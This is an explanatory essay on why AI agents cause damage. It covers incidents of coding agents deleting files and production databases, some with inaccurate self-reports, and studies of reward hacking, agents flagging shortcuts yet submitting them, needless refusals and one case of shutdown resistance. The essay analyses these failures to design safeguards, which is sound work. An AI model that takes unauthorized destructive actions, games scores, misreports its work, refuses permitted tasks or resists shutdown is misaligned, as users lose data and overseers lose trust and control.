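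Developers describe newer or private tools in the prompt. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tested agents on 86 functions, many of them for home-assistant tasks such as switching on lights or sending messages. The prompt describing these functions was about 34,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, with some details deliberately omitted. For example, the description of a function that sets a temperature doesn't give the unit.

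Agents also learn from what tools return. *Aegis* (Song, Su et al., 2025) studied agents that work with medical records, where one tool returns only some of a patient's records by default. The agents often didn't realize this and acted as if they had the full history.

An agent without other information may guess. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of agents at work and found that agents repeatedly acted too early, for example by guessing how a database was organized instead of inspecting it. Guessing a column name does little harm if no such column exists, because the database returns an error. The guess does more harm if the column exists but means something else, because the query returns a plausible answer.

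### Six mistakes about tools

The simplest mistake is a missed precondition. In *Beyond Perfect APIs*, an agent can change a light's color only when the light is on, and the instructions include this rule. When a user wanted the bathroom light orange, agents looked up the light and set the color without switching it on, so the call failed.

An agent misjudges an action's scope when the action affects more than the agent expects. The forum post *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* reports that a user lost games and other files in 2026 after a coding agent ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, bypassing the Recycle Bin. A reply called the scenario familiar and linked it to quotation marks in Windows commands. A misplaced quotation mark can cut a path short, so that the command targets a larger folder.

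An agent may not realize that deleting one thing also deletes another. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) that he did not expect his automated snapshots to disappear along with the database. People miss such side effects too, so a user may not be able to warn the agent.

Sometimes a tool call fails and the agent carries on as though it had worked, so every later step starts from a false belief about the state of its environment. The Gemini CLI file loss, described below, seems to have begun this way.

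Tools can also change after a model has been trained, leaving its knowledge of them out of date. Until April 2026, the `volumeDelete` call on the hosting platform Railway destroyed a storage volume immediately. Railway then began giving users 48 hours to undo the deletion (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). A model that learned the old behavior will be needlessly careful with this call. The opposite error is dangerous, because a model that expects a 48-hour grace period might delete something on a platform that has none.

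In the remaining case, the agent understands the tool but is in the wrong environment, which is strictly speaking a state error. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes an agent that received a request about a single database field and ended up dropping 87 tables. A settings file pointed at the production database, and the tool didn't check for this.

### The folder that Gemini CLI didn't check

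In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that works through the command line. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates his loss to July 21. He had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells the rest from Gupta's post-mortem:

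1. The agent noted, correctly, that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it. It suggested creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent didn't notice.
3. It ran `move` to send the files to the new folder.
4. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its changes. The agent couldn't find the files either.

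The agent believed that the folder existed and now contained the files. According to Gupta, there was no folder, and `move` renames a file if its destination doesn't exist. Each file would have received the same name and overwritten the previous one, leaving only the last.

If that is right, the agent made two errors. It didn't account for what `move` does when the destination is missing, but correcting this alone wouldn't have saved the files, because the agent thought the folder was there. The more important error was treating `mkdir` as certain to work, as a classical domain model does with every action. Listing the parent folder after `mkdir` would have shown the agent that the new folder was missing before it moved any files.

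But Gupta's explanation of the overwriting may be wrong. He wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command-line tool and had used AI to help analyze the loss. Commenters in the frontpage copy of the discussion noted that the Microsoft page he linked to doesn't describe this behavior. One wrote that `move` refuses to move several files to a single file name, and another that it creates the missing folder. A third pointed out that the overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but the output showed no such file.

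Even the failure of `mkdir` is partly an inference, since the agent wrote only that the command "likely failed silently". There is much stronger evidence that the agent went ahead without checking. Whichever commenter was right, a directory listing would have helped, because it would have shown whether the folder existed and, after the move, what was in it.

### A staging task and a production volume

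In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database when a coding agent deleted a storage volume on Railway. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which founder Jer Crane wrote little more than a day later, describes the incident. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, met a credential mismatch during a staging task and deleted the volume to fix it. It found an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains and used it to send `volumeDelete` with the volume's identification number. Railway's interface did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

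When Crane asked the agent to explain why it had deleted a volume that held production data, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only". It also said it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume ID and hadn't read Railway's documentation.

As with FLUSHDB, the agent's explanation fits either a state error (it thought only staging used the volume) or an action-model error (it thought a deletion made while working on staging would spare production even if both used the volume). Railway's documentation would have corrected the action-model error. Querying which services and environments were attached to the volume would have corrected the state error, and would probably have stopped the agent in either case, because the result would have included the word "production".

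Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It later quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" without the user's explicit request, and treated the rule as covering storage volumes. Read literally, the rule didn't apply, because Git is a program that tracks versions of code. Crane's account doesn't show how the agent understood the rule before acting, so it's unclear whether the agent falsely believed the deletion was allowed or ignored a rule it understood.

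Crane and Railway also had trouble establishing what the call had done. Crane reported that Railway keeps backups on the same volume they protect, so his latest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the old interface had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion, so someone who had learned from the dashboard how deletion works would have been wrong about the programming interface.

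### The wrong state file at DataTalks.Club

Kaya and colleagues attribute the loss at DataTalks.Club to an out-of-date Terraform state file. According to Grigorev, he had moved to a new computer without copying the state file, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began building duplicates of his live systems. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told his agent, Claude Code, to find and delete the duplicates.

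While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied an archive from his old computer. The agent unpacked it, and the old state file replaced the new one. The agent then wrote that removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created them. It ran `terraform destroy`. Grigorev thought this was logical and didn't stop it.

Both Grigorev and the agent believed that the command would remove the duplicates. But the state file now described the production systems, so Terraform deleted the database, the network and the load balancers. Listing the file's contents first would have shown that it covered production. Fortune (2026) also traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so no prompt led Grigorev to check the command.

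Claude had earlier tried to talk him out of managing the new website and the course platform in one Terraform setup. Taking that advice would have helped, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### What an apology is worth

When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model writes a new text based on the conversation so far. It can reread the commands and their outputs, but the conversation may not show what it expected when it chose a command. If so, the model has to infer a likely reason, much as an outsider would. Crane therefore gave his agent's explanation too much weight when he called it a confession and described it as the agent "on the record".

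One commenter in the frontpage discussion suggested testing a model's explanations of its own actions by making up a conversation in which it does something strange, then asking it why. The commenter said the model will give reasons for something it never did. Another commenter defended asking models what went wrong, because a model can read a long log much faster than a person and may spot that a command failed. Both points can be true, since a model may be good at finding the step that went wrong and still give a wrong account of the assumption behind it.

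The prompt can also influence an agent's explanation of what it did. The PocketOS agent began by quoting an order never to guess, then wrote that it had guessed. That may be accurate, but a model searching its instructions for the rule it broke would write the same thing.

Some of these explanations have been wrong about checkable facts. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. The agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*. The rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

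A short calculation shows how little an apology can reveal. Suppose we want to know whether an agent was mistaken about an action or knew what it would do. The apology changes the odds by this much:

$$\frac{P(\text{mistaken} \mid \text{apology})}{P(\text{knew} \mid \text{apology})} = \frac{P(\text{apology} \mid \text{mistaken})}{P(\text{apology} \mid \text{knew})} \times \frac{P(\text{mistaken})}{P(\text{knew})}$$

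If the agent would write "I guessed" 95% of the time when it was mistaken and 90% of the time when it knew, the apology shifts even odds that it was mistaken to only about 1.06 to 1. The apology is therefore very weak evidence of a mistake, even if it is true.

What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence of what it believed than what it writes afterward, because there is no damage yet to excuse. Before it destroyed anything, Grigorev's agent gave its reason for using Terraform, and that reason makes sense only if the agent thought it was removing the duplicates.

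### Information the agent lacked and information it ignored

When an agent misuses a tool, it may have lacked the right information or failed to use it. A better tool description helps in the first case but may do nothing in the second. Song and colleagues designed their study to separate the two. They drew 50 tasks from each of five benchmarks, covering airline bookings, shop orders, a file system, customer relations and medical records, and gave them to three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The researchers collected 142 failed attempts and labeled each by the first step that went wrong, so that an early error didn't also count as several later ones.

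They then changed the tools but not the models. When an agent moved to another folder, for instance, the tool now reported the new location and listed its contents. These are GPT-4.1's failures on the 150 tasks that they used to design the changes:

| First thing to go wrong | Original tools | Changed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't find all the information it needed | 13 | 2 |
| Was wrong about its current location | 3 | 1 |
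| Mishandled tool output that it had | 14 | 6 |
| Broke or misapplied a rule | 4 | 4 |
| Didn't follow the user's instructions | 7 | 11 |
| Ran out of turns or tokens | 12 | 8 |
| **Total** | **53** | **32** |

With the original tools, the agent lacked information or was wrong about its location in 16 of the 53 failures. In another 25, it had the information it needed but misused it. False beliefs about tools probably caused only a minority of these failures, though the categories don't correspond exactly to such beliefs, since an agent can fail to find a file without believing anything false about a tool.

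The clearest false belief was about medical records. Ten of GPT-4.1's 11 failures on the medical tasks came from not finding all the information, and a common cause was the tool that returned partial records. When Song and colleagues made the tool report how many records there were and how many the agent had retrieved, all ten of these failures disappeared. But the agent was now reading far more, and it failed four medical tasks because it ran out of turns or tokens. Similarly, failures to follow instructions rose in the airline and shop tasks because agents got past their first error and made another.

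Averaged over all three models, the changes raised success rates by 11.8% on these tasks and by 7.0% on tasks the researchers had held back. The 7.0% figure better indicates what a developer could expect elsewhere.

*Beyond Perfect APIs* measured how often agents ignore a precondition they have been told about, using 300 conversations that required 3,525 tool calls in total. Where a device had to be switched on first, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in its reasoning mode, was right 68.4% of the time, and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B 89.5%. The instruction was in the prompt, so Claude's errors were not due to missing information.

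The length of the prompt may be part of the reason. Song and colleagues found that agents miscalculated an average or picked the wrong item when working from the full prompt, but the model consistently got the answer right when given only the numbers for that step. Irrelevant material also caused errors. In *Beyond Perfect APIs*, adding sponsored items to search results lowered the share of correct calls from 59.8% to 47.0% on average across ten models.

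The same benchmark includes examples of agents falsely reporting success, but not how often this happens. In one example, a user wanted to text the last person who had messaged them. The tool for reading messages returned an error, with a hint that recent messages were still available. The agent ignored the hint, sent a greeting to the first person in the contact list, and reported that the message had arrived. The agent was right about what the sending tool does, and the message probably did arrive. Its mistake was to replace the user's request with an easier one, which a more accurate action model would not have prevented.

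Agents can also underestimate what their tools can do. Some of the rule errors in *Aegis* were refusals, where the agent told a customer that an upgrade was forbidden when the rules allowed it. In *Beyond Perfect APIs*, a service sometimes reported a limit that the agent could work around, but GPT-OSS-120B often just answered that the service was unavailable. Seven models averaged 2.77 out of 5 for handling these limits, compared with 3.72 for complete system failures, where they only had to report the problem. Replit's agent also underestimated its tools when it ruled out the rollback. An unnecessary refusal does less damage than a wrong deletion, but a user who believes it may give up on recoverable data.

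Roig's study gives some idea of what reduces guessing about database structures, though it has no comparable rate for how often this happens. He tested Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, sampling 30 attempts per model at each of ten tasks. Llama has more than ten times as many parameters as Granite but was only slightly better at some tasks that involved uncertainty. DeepSeek was the most reliable. Roig credits this mainly to reinforcement learning after its initial training, because an earlier DeepSeek model with the same architecture scored lower. This suggests that developers can train agents to check their environment before they act.

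These models are all old now, but newer ones still fail often. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 customer-service tasks with tools and a simulated, cooperative customer. It averaged 86.7% on airline tasks and 33.3% on banking tasks. These scores cover failures of every kind, so they don't measure how often the model had false beliefs about its tools. Some apparent failures may also be caused by the test. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from an earlier benchmark and found that in 244 of them the simulated customer had made an error that affected the task.

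### Catching the error before the damage

A check prevents a loss only if it comes before the irreversible step. Going by the accounts above, these checks could have caught the three errors in time:

| Check | Gemini CLI | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the tool's description in advance | Probably not: the agent would still think the folder exists | Only if the agent misunderstood the call | No: the command worked as described |
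| Read the state back after each step | Yes, after `mkdir` | No: the deletion was the first change | Yes, after unpacking the archive |
| Look up the target before acting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preview the action without doing it | Only if the preview shows the missing folder | Not available | Yes |

Developers can test tool descriptions before any agent uses them. A program runs each tool on throwaway data, with ordinary and awkward inputs, and a person or another model compares the results with the description. The commenters who tried `move` themselves did this by hand. Such tests could reveal a missing precondition, an undocumented side effect or a tool that returns only part of its data. They can't reveal that a settings file points at production, because that isn't a fact about the tool. Correcting a description also doesn't help if the agent doesn't follow it, as happened with the unlit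 lamps.

Reading the state back is the language-model version of execution monitoring. It works well when the step that fails is harmless and a dangerous one follows, as with `mkdir` and `move`. The best evidence for it here comes from *Aegis*, where errors about the current folder fell from three to one when the tool automatically reported the new location each time. However, three is a small number, and the researchers made several changes at once. Automatic reporting matters because an agent that is sure its command worked has no particular reason to check.

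If the first step is irreversible, the agent has to check what it would affect before taking it. At PocketOS, this would have meant querying Railway to find out what used the volume. Developers can require such a query before every deletion, so that the check doesn't depend on the agent having doubts.

A dry run goes further by showing what a command would do. Terraform's `plan` does this, and Grigorev's first warning came from its output, a long list of resources to create that should already have existed. He saw the list after the agent had begun applying the changes, so it had already created some duplicates when he stopped it. Nobody reviewed such a list before the later destruction. He now has the agent produce plans but runs every command himself. Many tools have no dry-run mode. In the benchmark that Roig analyzed, the tool for editing a file has one, but the tool for deleting a directory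 and everything in it doesn't.

A dry run would be more useful if the agent first wrote down what it expected the command to change and a program compared that list with the preview. At DataTalks.Club, the agent would presumably have listed the duplicates, while Terraform listed the production database. The mismatch would have stopped the command and left a record of what the agent believed at the time. None of the studies above measured how many errors this check would catch. It would miss any effect absent from both lists, such as snapshots that disappear with a database.

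An interface can also catch errors by refusing to act on a doubtful command. One commenter showed that Windows `move` stops with an error if the destination ends in a backslash and the folder doesn't exist. Linux `mv` does the same without a trailing slash when moving several files. Refusals work less well when the agent can override them. Prisma, which is promoting its own product, points out that some error messages name the option that turns the protection off, and that agents then use it. Song and colleagues built rule checks into their tools and added hints about what the rules allowed, but GPT-4.1 made as many rule errors afterward as before.

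Crane wants platforms to require a confirmation that an agent can't give, such as a reply to a text message. Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon, and now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control. Railway's 48-hour delay leaves time to undo a deletion, but a separate check still has to detect the mistake. Reading the state back after the deletion could not help PocketOS in April 2026, but it would have been enough with two days to undo the deletion.

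## The goal is wrong and the agent knows what its actions do

Listing a folder or previewing a deletion helps when an agent doesn't know what its command will do, but not when it knows and runs the command to get that result. Many AI safety researchers worry more about the second case.

The blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* illustrates the worry with a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may just aim badly. But if all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and none of the civilians did, it may have learned to shoot people in hats, and the child was wearing one. Better aim would make a drone that aims badly less likely to hit children, but it would make a drone that targets hats deadlier.

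*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent which stays capable across changes in its environment must have learned how that environment really works. So as agents become more capable, their action models should improve. But the proof takes the agent's goal as given. An agent can learn a goal that matches the training objective in every training situation but differs from it elsewhere, and becoming more capable won't correct that. If this argument is right, a growing share of the harm agents cause will come from wrong goals.

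*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) adds that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents. Accidents can also be serious, as PocketOS found, but the agent isn't aiming for a bad outcome when it causes one.

### A score that leaves out infections

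Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) so that the agent collects more of the reward its designers wrote. Reward misspecification means that the reward ranks outcomes differently than its designers do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses much the same definition and calls the written reward a proxy for what the developers want. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

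Suppose the hospital replaces its planner with a robot that earns one point for each wound it dresses. The hospital also cares about infections, and one infection matters as much to it as five dressed wounds. A quarter of the wounds that the robot dresses with dirty gloves become infected. Changing gloves takes time, so the robot dresses more wounds per shift if it skips this step:

| Policy | Wounds dressed | With dirty gloves | Infections | Written reward | True reward |
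|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always change gloves | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Sometimes change gloves | 10 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Never change gloves | 12 | 12 | 3 | 12 | −3 |

The robot predicts every number in the table correctly, including the infections. It never changes its gloves, because that earns the highest written reward, 12, and so it gets the worst true reward.

Adding the missing delete effect fixed the planner, but a similar fix wouldn't help this robot, which already knows that its gloves are dirty. Correcting its beliefs can even do harm. Suppose an earlier version wrongly believed that the store room opens only for a robot with clean gloves. It changed its gloves every time to avoid getting stuck, and so infected nobody. When engineers correct this belief, the robot stops changing its gloves, and the true reward falls from 8 to −3.

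*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes the same point about agents that plan with a learned action model and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is biased, a better action model can make the agent's behavior worse. Some corrections do improve behavior. If the robot learned that dirty gloves tear and slow it down, it would change them more often.

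Language models have shown the same problem when rewarded for winning people's approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. A written reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

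$$J_{\text{written}}(\pi) < J_{\text{written}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

The hospital's two rewards are hackable because switching from always changing gloves ($\pi$) to never changing them ($\pi'$) raises the written score from 8 to 12 but lowers the true score from 8 to −3. If no pair of policies has this property, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the written score can never lower the true one.

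The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth one point. If the written reward leaves out the kitchen, the written and true rewards are still unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. If the written reward leaves out the bedroom too, they are hackable. It then gives 1 point for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning only the other two rooms, although these are truly worth 1 and 2 points.

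Randomizing makes hacking possible even when the written reward omits only the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 on the written reward and 1.5 on the true one. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both, so the worse robot scores higher on the written reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any randomized policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and randomizing lets the agent adjust these frequencies by small amounts. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither gives every policy the same value, some small adjustment will raise the policy's value under one reward and lower it under the other.

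With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable rewards always exist. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) leaves out this condition when it cites the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, and concludes that every non-trivial proxy has exploits, which is more than they proved.

Calling a reward hackable is therefore a weak criticism, since it applies to almost every reward, including many that work well. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't judge from hackability whether the policy an agent ends up with is good or bad. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a stricter test, which compares the trained agent with a base policy, such as the way the hospital works now, and counts the result as reward hacking only if the agent's true reward is lower than the base policy's. If the hospital's staff now change gloves sometimes and get a true reward of 5, the robot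 that never changes them is reward hacking because its true reward is lower.

### More capable agents with worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a bad reward. They wrote nine misspecified rewards for an Atari game and for simulations of traffic, COVID policy and diabetes treatment, then trained neural networks of very different sizes on them. Five of the nine rewards produced policies with a low true reward, and in four of those five, the true reward fell sharply once the network reached a certain size.

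In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway traffic no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck. (Designers who write such a reward may also be mistaken about what the agent can do, if it never occurs to them that a car might just wait.)

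Better information didn't help either. In the COVID simulation, Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent a more accurate estimate of how many people were infected. Its written reward stayed about the same, while the true reward, which also counted political cost, fell slightly.

The type of misspecification seems to matter. Four of the nine rewards measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these produced a bad policy. Another four replaced or omitted something the designers cared about, for example by using speed in place of commute time, and three of these produced bad policies. The ninth measured speed on only part of the road and also produced a bad policy. The sample is small, but omitting something from a reward, such as infections, seems riskier than underweighting it.

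*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) later found a similar pattern in language models. It used eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it by recording an invalid sale. The paper compared four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The trained models exploited the scoring between 32% and 170% more often. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect, and it reduced cheating in at least one setting for every model.

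Cheating doesn't always increase with ability, though. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reach a correct answer by an invalid shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. This happened on 2.2% of common problems and 37.4% of problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Weaker models were more likely to do it when they couldn't solve a problem properly. Some agents may therefore cheat only because they can't do the task honestly.

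### The right reward and the wrong lesson

An agent can also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes programs that competently pursue an unintended goal that worked well in training but leads to bad results in new situations.

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else, which matched their intended goal exactly. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

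In another game, they rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When they reversed the ratio, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was correct, but the agent couldn't learn from it whether the color or the shape mattered.

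Langosco and colleagues say that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how its environment works, and its goals to understanding the reward. They conclude that the CoinRun agent's goal was at fault because it could still jump and dodge. But its goal might have been the coin, and it might have assumed that coins are always at the end of the level, although the coin was in plain view.

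*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) produced this problem in language models. The correct answer to every biased training question was A, so rewarding A was correct, but the models learned to choose the position rather than the answer. Further training on unbiased questions reversed this, though unevenly. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 new environments, to see whether an agent's training predicts what it will pursue elsewhere.

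### What agents write about their own shortcuts

Pan and colleagues' traffic agent had no concept of a commute's purpose. METR, an independent evaluator, made a similar point about an older agent that circled to collect bonuses in a boat-racing game. That agent had no concept of what people intended, so it couldn't have known it was cheating. Language models, by contrast, can describe what their users want.

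METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes what OpenAI's o3 did when asked to write a fast program. Its program found the answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing. The model explained the trick in a code comment, so it clearly knew what the program did. METR then asked it ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Like the PocketOS agent's apology, these answers came after the fact, but they show that the model could recognize the conflict.

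Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, collected much more evidence of this kind. They gave seven agents small machine-learning tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In one task, the data came from many sources, such as users or devices, and the value $y$ to predict for a source $e$ was

$$y = \beta^{\top} x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

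The intended approach is to learn how the features $x$ predict $y$. But each source has an offset $b_e$ that can't be predicted from the features, and the same sources appear in the training set and the public test set. An agent can therefore make predictions by averaging a source's past values. This performs very well on the public test set but fails on the hidden data, where every source is new.

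Two language models acting as judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking on average, and they agreed on 681 runs. Another model then sorted these by what the agent had written:

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Raised only general concerns about overfitting | 225 | 33.0% |
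| Showed no awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
| Wrote nothing usable | 6 | 0.9% |

In 59.3% of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned its validity, and in 92.4% it showed at least some awareness. These figures are good evidence that most of the agents understood what their code did, but weaker evidence that they knew the user would object. An agent that describes a shortcut as a success may think it has done well, since it was told that the goal was simply to get the best score. It may also expect future data to come from the same sources, as a company's data often does when it has regular customers. The agent clearly saw a problem only in the 16.6% of runs where it questioned the method. In some of those runs it may have seen the problem too late, because the agents wrote their final summaries after their time for experiments was up.

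### Telling the agent what counts

Prasad and colleagues repeated every task with a rule added to the prompt. Under this rule, a better score didn't count if it depended on leaked data or similar shortcuts, and the agent was supposed to discard such work and report the problem. If agents had been hacking only because they misunderstood what the user wanted, the rule should have stopped them.

The rule cut GPT-5.4's hacking rate from 62.2% to 37.8% but didn't reduce Kimi K2.5's. The average reduction across the seven agents was 6.2 percentage points. Roughly two-fifths of GPT-5.4's hacking therefore looks like an authorization error, a false belief that the user would accept the shortcut. The rest continued after the user had ruled out the shortcut, as expected if the agent's goal was wrong. Kimi's hacking doesn't seem to have come from ignorance of the rule.

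But neither result shows whether the agent's beliefs or its goal caused the behavior. The rule gives the agent both information and an order. An agent that already knew the shortcut was unwelcome, but cares about explicit orders, would also stop when it read the rule. GPT-5.4's improvement could have come from either the information or the order. Kimi may not have recognized that the rule forbade its method, since it showed no awareness in 16 of the 34 runs that both judges called hacking. An agent like that needs to learn what leaked data looks like, and its goal may be fine. The judges counted agents as hacking even when they had overfitted to the public test without knowing it. Kimi's results are also hard to interpret because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs.

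In 282 matched pairs of runs, the agents hacked both with and without the rule. Where their writing could be compared, the share that called their method invalid rose from 9.7% without the rule to 26.5% with it. The agents that admitted this under the rule could see that they had broken it, but they submitted the work anyway. Some of the increase must come from the instruction to report problems, which they followed while ignoring the instruction to discard the work. A user who read the summary would at least have learned about the shortcut from these admissions.

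### Incidents chosen because the agent knew

METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught every case.

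The catalogue shows that agents sometimes knowingly overreach, at least if METR has correctly judged what the agents knew, which is difficult when public reports give few details. It can't show how common this is compared with honest mistakes, because METR included only cases that looked deliberate and so would have left out an agent that emptied the wrong database by accident.

How METR found the cases also affects the numbers. It took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 cheating solutions. Companies anonymously shared two more. The other 24 came from public documents, and 21 of those were in Anthropic's reports on its models. This could equally be because Anthropic's models overreach more often or because Anthropic publishes more about it. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

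### Perhaps the agent has misread the user

Some apparent reward hacking may be an honest misunderstanding of what the user wants. Users leave much unsaid, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes the prompt as an imperfect proxy for the user's intention. An agent can therefore follow the prompt exactly and unknowingly defeat the user's purpose.

Some evidence supports this. When METR asked o3 about its hacking on certain other tasks, the model reliably said that it had done what the user wanted. Before building their own benchmark, Prasad and colleagues removed four rules from an existing one, including a ban on training on the test questions. Claude agents then cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four when the rules were in place. The researchers think the agents now took the prompt as permission to do anything for a high score. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation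 or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a model that had resisted shutdown stopped resisting once the prompt included an instruction that shutdown took priority.

Sometimes the agent is also wrong about the facts. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often assumed that the answers to some coding problems were stored where it could read them, and wrote code to fetch them, but there were no answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because training had probably taught the model to look, but acknowledged that it's unclear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating. The attempt suggests that the agent had a bad goal as well as a false belief about its situation.

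But clearer instructions don't always prevent reward hacking. On another task, METR told o3 to solve the problem as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. None of these instructions made much difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt said the work would help scientists and had real-world consequences. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that forbidding a specific exploit reduced it substantially but didn't eliminate it. Misunderstanding explains some reward hacking, and probably a good deal of it where instructions are vague, but it can't easily explain why a model does what the prompt has just forbidden.

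### Detecting a misspecified reward

The simplest way to detect a misspecified reward is to measure the intended outcome separately and compare it with the score. The hospital could have a nurse check a sample of wounds for infection a week later. *BAITBENCH* uses a hidden test set for this. On the tasks that measured prediction error, the typical gap between public and hidden results was 1.005 for runs judged as hacking and 0.012 for the others. The judges saw the hidden results, so this doesn't independently confirm their judgments, but the gap in the hacking runs is so large that anyone with the hidden data would notice it.

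A separate measure works only if it captures what the score missed. Ren and colleagues' models gave correct answers, so checking the answers against a second key would not have revealed the shortcuts they took. Finding those shortcuts requires reading the solutions, which is harder to automate. The researchers' automatic judge found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed.

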